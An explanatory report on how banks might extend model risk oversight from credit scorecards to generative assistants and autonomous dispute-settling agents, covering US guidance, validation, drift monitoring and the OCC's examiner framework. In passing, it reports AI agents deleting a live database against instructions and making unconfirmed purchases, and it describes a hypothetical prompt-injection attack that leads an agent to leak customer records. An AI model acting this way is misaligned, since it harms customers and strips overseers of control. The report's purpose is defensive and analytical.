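# Extending company oversight of AI from predictive models to generative models and autonomous agents

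## How companies oversee predictive models

Model risk management is how a company, typically a bank, registers, checks, approves and monitors its models. Banks built these routines around models that produce numbers, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the price of a bond that rarely trades. Companies now also use AI that writes text and AI that carries out whole tasks in their software. To oversee these systems, they usually start from the routines they already have.

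A predictive model turns defined inputs into a number or a class that someone can later compare with what happened. A credit scorecard, the standard example, takes facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, and returns a score that corresponds to a probability of default.

A generative model produces open-ended text, code or images. Usually a supplier builds it and many customers use it for many purposes. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* uses the term "general-purpose AI" for such systems, which can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts.

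An agent is a generative model set up to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes it as a model that runs in a loop with tools, observing, planning and acting over many steps with limited or deferred human review. Agents differ from ordinary generative AI by degree. The law firm Withers (2026), writing about a framework Singapore published in January 2026, places the border at "some degree of independent planning and action taking". A tool call is a single action the agent takes in another system, such as reading a customer record or issuing a refund. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final result.

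A hypothetical bank, whose figures here are all illustrative, uses a predictive model, a generative model and an autonomous agent. The predictive model is a credit scorecard that rates applicants for personal loans. The generative model is a supplier's language model, which the bank's assistant uses to draft letters to customers. The agent settles customers' disputes over card charges. Each day it handles 2,000 cases with 15 tool calls each, or 30,000 calls in total, and issues 800 refunds, 40 of them above $500. The bank has a long-established oversight routine only for the scorecard.

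### The US guidance

Model risk management is not specific to finance, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, but its most mature written form is in banking. Written guidance in the United States dates back to at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners how to review credit scoring models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, issued joint guidance in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted it in 2017.

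Bankers call the 2011 text SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The text covers how banks develop, use and govern their models, as well as validation, the focus of earlier texts. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains the detailed version.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is twelve pages long, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. It is explicitly non-binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act where poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices.

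In *Model risk guidance, private fund reporting and more* (2026), the consultancy PwC interpreted the change as a move from detailed standards to each bank's own judgement. According to PwC, banks have more freedom but must now defend their choices without detailed regulatory language to support them. Most of the sequence of steps remains, and the 2011 text is still the better description of what each step involves.

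### From definition to validation

A bank first has to decide what counts as a model. The Federal Reserve's 2011 definition covered any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could include expert judgement as long as the output was quantitative. The 2026 definition adds the word "complex" and drops mathematical theories from the list. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The invented bank's scorecard is a model under both definitions. The spreadsheet that calculates a borrower's monthly instalment and the rule that rejects applicants under 18 are not models under the 2026 definition.

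Every model then goes into the register, which US supervisors call the inventory. The FDIC text has a fairly full list of what belongs in an entry:

- the model's purpose, its actual use and any restrictions on that use
- its inputs and outputs, including other models that feed it
- the people responsible for developing and validating it
- the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the model should remain valid
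- whether it is working properly, when it last changed, and any exceptions to policy

The list includes models under development and recently retired models, and a variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry. In 2026 the agencies replaced these details with a general standard of having enough information to understand the models' risks, both individually and combined. The combined risks matter because models share data and assumptions. If a bank's scorecard and its model for setting loan-loss reserves both rely on the same credit bureau file, an error in that file affects both, and the bank can see the connection only through a central list.

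The bank next assigns the model a risk tier. SR 26-2 bases a model's materiality on its purpose and its exposure, which is how much business depends on its output. A model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk counts as more material than one that does neither. The bank then weighs the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and number of assumptions. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and notice if its use grows. The invented bank uses the scorecard to decide who gets a loan, so it puts the scorecard in the top tier.

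In validation, people who did not develop a model critically examine whether it works as intended and what its limits are. Part of this is checking that the design is conceptually sound. For a bank's credit scorecard, the validator asks why the developers chose its variables, whether the data resemble the bank's customers, and how the score responds to small changes in the inputs. If a 1% rise in stated income moves an applicant by two score bands, something is wrong with the scorecard even if its average accuracy is good. If the developers used data only from salaried borrowers, the validator would record that as a limit, and the bank would have no grounds for trusting the scores of self-employed applicants.

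US supervisors call the principle behind this work "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. Under the 2011 guidance, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with loan volume has little incentive to find fault with a credit scorecard. One who knows nothing about lending may miss a variable that makes no commercial sense, and one with no standing in the bank may find a fault that nobody then fixes. Nagaraj and Lee describe effective challenge as an adversarial process rather than a document review, and say it loses its value if any of the three elements is missing. The 2026 guidance keeps the principle but replaces incentives with independence.

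It is hard to tell from a bank's organisation chart whether it has effective challenge. The FDIC text offers a more practical test, which is whether the bank has a record of cases in which validation led it to change a model or how it used one. The text also warns against leaving challenge to the people who use the model, since users seldom question an error that works in their favour. A sales team, for example, has less reason to complain about bad customers the scorecard accepts than about good ones it turns away.

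### Testing the scorecard against what happened

The other main part of validation is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Its best-known form is the backtest, in which the bank compares forecasts for a period the developers did not use to build the model with the actual results over the same horizon as the forecast.

Suppose the scorecard sorts borrowers into five bands and predicts a twelve-month default rate for each. The bank takes 10,000 loans that it made after the developers finished the scorecard, 2,000 in each band, and counts the defaults in each band over twelve months. For each band, the table shows the range in which the number of defaults should fall 95% of the time if the predicted rate is right.

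| Score band | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | 95% range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 1% | 20 | 11–29 | 18 |
| 2 | 2% | 40 | 28–52 | 43 |
| 3 | 4% | 80 | 63–97 | 84 |
| 4 | 7% | 140 | 118–162 | 150 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 12% | 240 | 212–268 | 290 |

The scorecard ranks borrowers correctly, since each band has a higher default rate than the one before it. But it underestimated defaults in band 5, forecasting 12% when 14.5% of borrowers defaulted. The model would have passed a test of ranking alone, which is why the guidance recommends several tests.

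The ranges assume that borrowers default independently of one another. In a recession they do not, so defaults can fall outside a range even when the model is sound. Here, almost all the excess defaults are in one band, which suggests that the cause is not the general economy but something the scorecard leaves out about its riskiest borrowers. The validator would look for that missing factor first.

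At approval, the bank uses these findings to decide whether and how the model may be used. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them. If the bank cannot fix them within the model's framework, it should reject the model. PwC noted that the 2026 text no longer treats approval as a separate, explicit step. The text says that validation generally comes before first use, but it allows exceptions for urgent business needs. In those cases, the bank should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Someone at the bank still has to decide whether to use the model. For the scorecard, a sensible decision would be to allow its use for salaried applicants and add a margin to the predicted losses in band 5 until the developers have corrected the rate.

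### Watching for change

Lenders like to keep a scorecard for a long time once they have it, as *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* observes, and so they need to know whether it still fits the people who apply. A backtest answers slowly, because defaults take months to appear. The population stability index gives an earlier signal. It compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share when the developers built the model:

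PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

GARP, an association of risk managers, explains that when the first factor is negative, the logarithm is also negative. Each term is therefore zero or positive, so shifts in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

When the hypothetical bank's scorecard was new, each of its five risk bands held 20% of applicants. This year the bands hold 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, from safest to riskiest.

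| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The sum is about 0.135. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change and a value above 0.25 means significant change, so this is a moderate shift. *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) describes a team that treats 0.10 as its warning line. A team using that line would now have to decide whether to review the model.

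The thresholds are crude because they don't account for sample size. With five bands and only 100 applicants in each of the two samples, chance alone produces an index of about 0.08 on average, and pushes it over 0.10 more than a quarter of the time. With 10,000 applicants in each sample, the average falls to about 0.0008, so a value of 0.135 certainly reflects a real shift.

After a real shift, the scorecard may still be correctly rating what is now a riskier set of applicants. But the shift makes the error found in the backtest more serious, because the weakest band now holds the most people. With bands of equal size, the scorecard predicts an overall default rate of 5.2%. If the bank's loans matched this year's mix of applicants, the scorecard would predict about 6.6%, while the default rates from the backtest would give about 7.5%.

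The bank can also learn from its loan officers, who sometimes overrule a score. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should record why and track how those loans turn out. If the officers' decisions regularly beat the scorecard, the model probably needs revision. The 2026 guidance replaces this and other specific expectations with a general one, that the bank should check whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

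Suppose the developers raise the predicted default rate for band 5. Under the 2011 guidance, a material change needs validation before it takes effect, and the guidance recommends running the original and adjusted models side by side against actual outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better, it needs more work. The 2011 guidance also called for a review of every model at least once a year. The newer guidance sets no minimum and lets the frequency depend on factors such as the model's purpose and how much it has changed. A top-tier model with a known error and a changing population would probably need review more than once a year.

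### What makes the routine work

All of this depends on the scorecard staying the same between checks. Its formula is fixed, so the same application always gets the same score. The FDIC text also calls for controls that let only approved people change the code, and for a log of every change. A validation report from March therefore still describes the model running in October.

Oversight also depends on an outcome the bank can measure. A borrower either defaults within twelve months or does not, so nobody at the bank has to judge whether a score was good. The bank can test the model's scores against thousands of similar cases as they accumulate.

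The score affects a loan only through a cut-off that the bank has chosen or a loan officer who can refuse the loan. When the backtest shows that band 5 is riskier than the scorecard predicts, the bank can raise the cut-off that afternoon and leave the model unchanged while its developers work out why.

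## Where that oversight fails for generative models and agents

If the hypothetical bank applies its scorecard routine to the drafting assistant and the dispute agent, it carries over eight assumptions. Most of them did not need to be stated when every model at least roughly met them.

| Assumption | Drafting assistant | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a quantitative estimate | Fails | Fails |
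| The same input gives the same output | Fails | Fails, and the steps vary too |
| A true outcome arrives to compare with | Fails | Holds for some cases |
| The company controls the version | Fails | Fails |
| One model has one use | Fails | Holds for the purpose, fails for the actions |
| A person or fixed rule acts on the output | Holds while staff check every letter | Fails |
| Each output can be judged alone | Mostly holds | Fails |
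| Risk changes slowly enough for periodic review | Partly holds | Fails |

### Outputs that are not estimates

The FDIC's text of the 2011 guidance divides a model into three components: one takes in data and assumptions, one turns them into estimates, and one turns the estimates into useful business information. The scorecard fits this description, but the assistant doesn't, because the letters it writes aren't estimates. Its language model does calculate a probability for each possible next word, but nobody at the bank uses those probabilities.

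The bank could add a margin for band 5 of the scorecard because an estimate can be too high or too low. No margin can correct a letter that gives the right balance but the wrong deadline for a complaint. The usual measures for models that sort cases into classes don't help much either. *Responsible Innovation* (2025) points out that precision and recall often fail to capture hallucinations, which are plausible but incorrect outputs.

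The dispute agent's output is an action, so Nagaraj and Lee argue that the bank should measure its consequences (how far it reaches and whether anyone can reverse it) instead of estimation error. Two equally mistaken tool calls can do very different amounts of harm. The bank loses a second or two if the agent looks up the wrong transaction before the right one, but it loses the money if the agent refunds a fraudster who empties the account that evening.

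### The same case, handled differently

The scorecard's formula is fixed, but a language model normally picks each next word partly at random, so the assistant can write two different letters from the same instruction. The bank can reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), which covers financial tasks such as summaries and database queries, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time at this setting, but larger models were less consistent. A bank that needs exact repeatability may therefore have to accept a less capable model.

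Variation is greater in agents because they sample at every step of their reasoning, as *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) points out. Two identical requests can therefore lead an agent to call different tools in a different order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes variation in whether a run succeeds, in the path it takes and in what it costs. At the bank, one customer might get a refund while another with the same dispute is refused one. Even if both get refunds, an auditor may find that the agent checked the delivery record in only one case.

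The variation is large in recent models. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results differed between runs on 18% of 50 repeated tasks for the model GPT-Sol and on 46% for Sonnet. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet succeeded at least once on 24 but every time on only 12. Any of those 24 could have passed a single test. The rate of variation also depended on the tasks chosen. The same Sonnet configuration varied on only about 25% of the larger set, from which the 50 tasks came. A validator who runs each of the bank's test disputes once therefore learns little about what the agent will do with the next one.

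### Outcomes that never arrive

The bank can check a letter's facts against the customer's account, but it has to judge whether the letter was clear, complete and fair, because no later event will show whether it was.

The bank does learn that some of the dispute agent's decisions were wrong. A merchant may prove that a parcel arrived, or a customer may complain about a refusal and win. But a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to report it, so the bank hears about wrong refusals more often than wrong refunds. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in card-fraud models, where approved fraud shows up directly as a loss, while the harm from declining an honest customer is diffuse and delayed. Feedback on the scorecard is also one-sided, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected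 would have repaid.

Harmful actions by agents are rare, so there may be hardly any outcomes for the worst errors, whereas the backtest had 585 defaults. Nagaraj and Lee add that attackers change their methods to get around existing controls, which makes past frequencies a poor guide.

### Changes the bank did not make

The bank controls changes to its scorecard, but the assistant and the agent run on a supplier's model, which the supplier can update on its own schedule. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that a model the bank validated yesterday may today have different weights (the numbers it learned in training). Because nobody at the bank made the change, it doesn't trigger a new validation.

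The agent has more parts that can change. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists its model, tools, credentials and environment. An agent that was within its limits can move outside them without the company explicitly deciding to allow it. If the bank's IT department adds a bulk-email function to a tool the dispute agent already uses, the agent can immediately do something no validator has examined. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose assessing the deployment, meaning a particular model version with its tools, credentials, settings and owner. The same product poses a different risk with live credentials than with read-only access in a test environment.

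The assumption that a model has a single use also fails. The 2026 guidance from the FDIC and its fellow agencies recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application. If the bank wanted to use its loan scorecard for credit cards, it would set up a project and the validators would hear of it. But the assistant gets a new use whenever an employee types a new kind of request, such as one for a reply to a bereaved relative instead of a change-of-address notice. Validators cannot cover every request in advance. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people can express even one task in several forms, which makes exhaustive validation infeasible.

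The dispute agent has one purpose but an open-ended set of actions. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, compare it with ordinary software, where an engineer can list every call by reading the code. An agent chooses its calls and their details while it runs.

Large banks face this problem with many agents at once. According to Hsu and colleagues, BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. The bank could not use the scorecard's validation routine on so many changing agents, and a single assessment of the whole platform would be too broad to set limits for any one of them.

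### Actions with nobody in between

An error in the scorecard costs the bank nothing until someone makes a loan. Nagaraj and Lee observe that a wrong estimate usually doesn't lead straight to a loss, because there is time to review the decision and a chance to reverse it. The drafting assistant's errors can also be caught before they cause a loss, as long as an employee reads each letter before sending it. If employees approve letters without reading them, the approval step remains but no longer catches errors.

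Without that check, a model's text alone can create an obligation for the company. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

The dispute agent pays 800 refunds a day without a person approving them, and instructions are a weak substitute for that approval. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and another in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

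Even a check on every action would miss some breaches, because a sequence of permitted actions can cause harm. To settle disputes, the bank allows the agent to read a customer's file and to email a merchant for proof of delivery. Suppose the agent reads the file, which contains the customer's address, balance and other card payments, and then copies it into the email. The bank has disclosed the customer's financial records to an outsider, even though it allows both kinds of tool call. If the agent had sent the email before opening the file, it would have had nothing from the file to disclose.

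A dishonest merchant could cause this deliberately through prompt injection, by placing instructions in a document the agent reads so that the agent follows them. Ordinary access controls offer little protection. As Oswal and Cadeddu explain, a gateway can allow or block access to the email system, but what the message contains and who receives it often matter more. Rules on sequences of actions can provide part of the missing protection.

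The drafting assistant mostly escapes this problem, because an employee can usually judge a letter by reading it alongside the customer's account.

### Small errors over a long run

Judging each tool call alone also hides how errors accumulate. Suppose the dispute agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The probability that a 15-step run contains no error is 0.99^15, or about 86%, so about 14% of cases, or 280 of the 2,000 handled each day, would contain at least one error. A report that counted calls would show an error rate of only 1% for the same day, with 300 errors in 30,000 calls.

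If h is the chance of an error at each step and T is the number of steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Nagaraj and Lee use this formula for harmful actions. Under the formula, the risk rises slightly more slowly than the number of steps, although they describe it as rising faster. With h at 1%, doubling the run from 15 to 30 steps raises the share of runs with an error from 14% to 26%. The table shows the share of runs without any error.

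| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 95% |

To keep errors to 1% of its 15-step runs, the agent could get only about one call in 1,500 wrong.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, and neither is quite true. Errors tend to cluster in hard cases. Suppose 1,800 of the daily cases are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and 200 are hard, with a rate of 9.1%. The agent still makes 300 errors a day, but only about 180 cases contain at least one. An agent may also notice that a search returned the wrong transaction and search again. The figure of 280 is therefore a count of cases with a mistake at any step, and fewer will end in a wrong decision.

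Better models should make fewer errors, but they are not automatically more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their measures of reliability were consistency, resistance to small changes in conditions, and how well a model's stated confidence matched its results.

### Reviews that come too late

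The mix of applicants the scorecard rates shifts slowly, so a bank can manage the change through scheduled reviews. But the dispute agent's behavior can change overnight, and the agent acts hundreds of times a day. If a fault appears the day after a quarterly review, the agent will issue about 72,000 refunds before the next review.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that every stage of the oversight routine is too static for generative models and agents. Risk tiers are assigned on the assumption that the model and its data are stable, and a single validation cannot cover behaviour that varies between runs. They call for real-time monitoring and say that traditional institutions often still depend on manual periodic reviews. They base their argument on how the systems work and do not measure how much harm slow reviews have caused.

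Frequent reports can also miss a change if they track only results. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that an agent's outputs can stay stable while its reasoning shifts. The dispute agent might still refund 40% of cases but start accepting any uploaded receipt as proof. The refund rate would look normal until fraudsters noticed the change and exploited it.

The assistant is exposed to the same supplier updates. Employees read its letters, so they would probably notice within days if more of the letters needed correcting.

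### Strains that predictive models already caused

Several of these problems are older than generative AI. *Shearman & Sterling Discusses Financial Regulators' Request on How Firms Use AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that in 2021 US regulators asked financial firms about models that are hard to explain and about AI that keeps learning from new data, which the regulators called "dynamic updating". Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading model retrains every month and relies on a component from an outside supplier. Even though this model only produces a trading signal, a validation report on it can be out of date within weeks.

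Many banks also buy credit or fraud scores from vendors that keep their methods secret. Under the 2026 guidance, it is sound practice to validate these products even though the bank may not receive the code, data or methodology. Some predictive models also act without a person, such as the card-fraud systems described by Hsu and colleagues, which approve or decline a payment within milliseconds.

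In each of these cases, the bank could rely on another part of the routine. It can backtest a credit score even though the model is secret, because it sees which borrowers default. The fraud system can only approve or decline, under rules set in advance. With the dispute agent, the bank loses most of these safeguards at once. It cannot see inside the supplier's model, it learns the true outcome in only some cases, and no fixed rule limits the agent to two possible actions.

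### Stretching model risk management or replacing it

Specialists disagree about the remedy. Some would extend model risk management to cover the new systems. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) keeps the two main parts of validation but adapts them. The review of conceptual soundness includes prompt design and model tuning, and outcomes analysis checks for patterns of error and false statements.

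Nagaraj and Lee also favour model risk management as the template for a single company. They think its governance process carries over well, including the register, independent challenge and continued monitoring, but they see no equivalent of capital, the money a bank holds against unexpected losses. A reserve that would cover a bad loan cannot retrieve leaked customer data.

The best argument for stretching existing oversight to cover these systems is that independent challenge and proportionality do not require a numerical output. An independent validator can ask whether the dispute agent refuses valid claims. Proportionality lets the bank put most of this effort into the agent that pays out money and less into the assistant whose letters an employee checks.

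However, extending existing oversight to agents can fail to account for what they can access. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that two agents can be equally accurate while one can only read data and the other can write to a trading system. A scheme that grades only outputs would treat them alike. They also think that adding a column for tools to the register would not be enough, because people update registers periodically and an agent's tools and connections can change between updates. They propose a register that software keeps current and that blocks any agent without a valid approval. So far they have demonstrated it only in a simulation with 17 agents.

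The other camp would treat agents like staff or software. Companies already control which systems employees and programs may enter, and record what they do there. They also manage operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company sells software for controlling agents, argue for access control because even a perfectly well-behaved agent needs limits on its authority, which depends on how a company deploys the agent and not on the model. A bank can enforce such limits before an action takes effect and without understanding the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists least privilege, meaning no more access than the task requires, first among its ten principles for managing agents.

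Nagaraj and Lee consider banks' methods for operational losses a better fit for agent incidents than credit-risk methods. The operational-loss methods combine how often rare events occur with how severe they are. Nagaraj and Lee also prove, within their mathematical model, that detection or repair after the fact cannot make a sufficiently large irreversible harm acceptable, so the bank has to remove the agent's ability to cause it. The proof assumes that human review cannot stop the action in time, and the result weakens if review catches some cases.

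An agent can stay within its access rights and still make bad decisions. Suppose the bank let the dispute agent issue refunds only up to $500. The 760 smaller refunds it issues each day would all be within its authority, and any number of them could be wrong. The comparison with staff also fails for repeated errors, because ten agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistake, while ten employees tend to make different ones.

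Oswal and Cadeddu explain that companies would need to rebuild their existing controls for staff and software. Staff accounts are designed for people who join, change jobs and leave, whereas an agent may exist for a single task. If an agent borrows an employee's login, nobody can tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent acted. Oswal and Cadeddu's design addresses these problems, and they describe how it works and what it costs to run, but they report no measured results from companies that use it.

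The two approaches cover different failures, so a bank needs both, and it has to decide who looks for failures that neither covers. The validators at the hypothetical bank would test whether the dispute agent's refunds are correct. Its security team would confirm that the agent may read customer files and email merchants. The email that discloses a customer's file would pass both reviews, so catching it would require someone to examine the agent's whole run.

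## What regulators now expect

US regulators have left the hypothetical bank to work out how to combine model validation with access control. Their model guidance excludes the bank's drafting assistant and dispute agent, and the documents that do cover these systems are aids for examiners. Singapore has gone further for financial firms. The European Union has a binding law, but it classifies AI by use, and the bank's scorecard would probably face the strictest treatment of its systems.

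A company has to check whether each regulatory text covers a given AI system and what the regulator can do if the company ignores that text.

### The US exclusion

SR 26-2, the April guidance on models from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies add in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls on any tool, process or system outside the guidance. The bank still has to govern its assistant and its agent, but it has to choose the method. In Bulletin 2026-13, which announced the guidance to national banks, the OCC repeated the exclusion but left out the statement about controls, so a manager who read only the bulletin could easily conclude that nothing was expected.

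The exclusion depends on a model's technology, even when its output is a number. If the bank used a language model to read loan applications and estimate the probability of default, the guidance would not cover the model because it is generative, even though the bank could backtest those estimates as it does the scorecard's. The guidance would cover a conventional machine-learning model that flags card fraud. If the dispute agent looked up a customer's credit score before deciding on a refund, the guidance would cover the scorecard but not the agent that acted on the score.

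Laws that don't mention AI constrain the bank more than any of this guidance. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, though it can make a breach harder to detect. For example, US credit card rules normally require an issuer to acknowledge a customer's written billing dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. If the dispute agent loses track of a case and a deadline passes, the bank has broken the rule whether or not any guidance covers agents.

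When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether they have issued it. A request for information only collects comments, so it would not place any duty on banks, but it would give them a chance to influence any later guidance.

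Regulators began asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. By June, they had started doing so during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

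### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives examiners a more specific framework for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new official term for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC took the term from Executive Order 14434, published in the Federal Register on 2 October 2026, and defines it as the same technologies together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A system does not need to be superhuman to fall within the framework, which covers even a drafting assistant.

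The framework mainly addresses generative and agentic AI because the April guidance already covers other models. It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Human control and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The last column below applies each pillar to the hypothetical bank's dispute agent.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the dispute agent |
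|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which actions may it take, and which are off limits? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What happens if it pays the wrong person? |
| Control | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What prevents it from emailing a customer's file to a merchant? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human control, performance monitoring, reporting | Who watches it, and who answers for its refunds? |
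| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | How would the bank settle disputes if it had to switch the agent off? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit and independent challenge | How does the bank know that the controls still work? |

All of these expectations reflect the idea that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By that reasoning, an examiner would probably spend more time on the hypothetical bank's dispute agent than on its assistant, even if both ran on the same language model. The possible consequences, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight may all affect how a bank ranks its uses of AI.

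The framework treats model risk management as one of sixteen components. According to Morrison Foerster, some of its principles may help with validation and monitoring, but banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their checks to how quickly the system changes, how much its outputs vary and how far it relies on models that a supplier keeps updating. Assumptions about all three were among those that failed when the bank applied its scorecard routine to the agent. Monitoring may also have to cover rare events that could cause material harm, not just average performance. A dashboard showing that the agent settled 98% of cases correctly would not be enough if the other 2% included a leaked customer file.

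None of this creates a new requirement. The document uses "may" and "could" throughout, and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. The bank should manage an error by the dispute agent as it would any other operational or compliance risk.

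The framework is still likely to influence what banks do. Examiners cannot fault a bank for departing from it, but they may use it to choose their questions, and they can still act against unsafe practices. A bank that cannot say which actions its agent may take will struggle to show that it controls the agent. A sensible bank would prepare answers for its most consequential systems and leave the rest of the sixteen components until an examiner asks. The OCC also intends to update the framework regularly, so a bank that built its whole programme around the November version might soon have to rebuild it.

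### State examiners and voluntary frameworks

If the hypothetical bank had a state charter, it would answer to a state agency and to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC instead of the OCC. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Most of these banks are small. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state agencies' umbrella body, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that the agencies supervise 3,472 banks, which hold 33% of the industry's assets.

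CSBS released its own examination playbook on 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC's framework. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to a CSBS release carried by Targeted News Service. Lenders that have never had a federal bank examination may therefore face questions about their AI. Like the OCC's framework, the playbook is a resource for examiners. It contains questions, documents and risk tiers they may use, and it covers the generative systems that federal model guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by mid-November, state regulators were making AI oversight part of routine supervision.

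The playbook may be more relevant than SR 26-2 for many smaller banks. SR 26-2 is mainly for large banks, but a small state bank can buy the same dispute agent as a large national one.

Banks that want more detail can use a voluntary framework for the financial sector, which the US Treasury announced on 18 February 2026. Vixio's *United States Advances Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture for Financial Services* describes it as part of an approach based on voluntary frameworks, coordination among supervisors and existing regulation. More than 100 financial institutions helped to develop the framework. It has 230 control objectives, many of them tied to a named owner and to evidence that an auditor could inspect, according to the law firm Lowenstein in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Lowenstein expects the framework to matter more than its voluntary status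 suggests, because state regulators look to such documents for examples of good practice. The firm advises on compliance and so has an interest in that prediction, but the mechanism is plausible, since examiners can compare other banks against the list once many banks follow it.

Securities brokers have a little more freedom in how they organise AI oversight. FINRA, which oversees them, suggests a framework for supervision, governance or model risk management of generative AI, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI in the Crosshairs*. So a broker could put its language models under the people who supervise staff instead of the people who validate models. FINRA also tells firms to consider how attackers might use AI against them, which a validation team would not normally examine.

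The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI risk framework for companies in any sector. Early in 2026 it began work on standards for agents, including how an agent should identify itself to other systems and how those systems should check what it is authorised to do. Regulators have so far mostly listed identity and access as matters to consider. Technical standards could give companies a common way to handle them, and would help with the problem of agents using an employee's login.

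### Singapore's guidelines and its framework for agents

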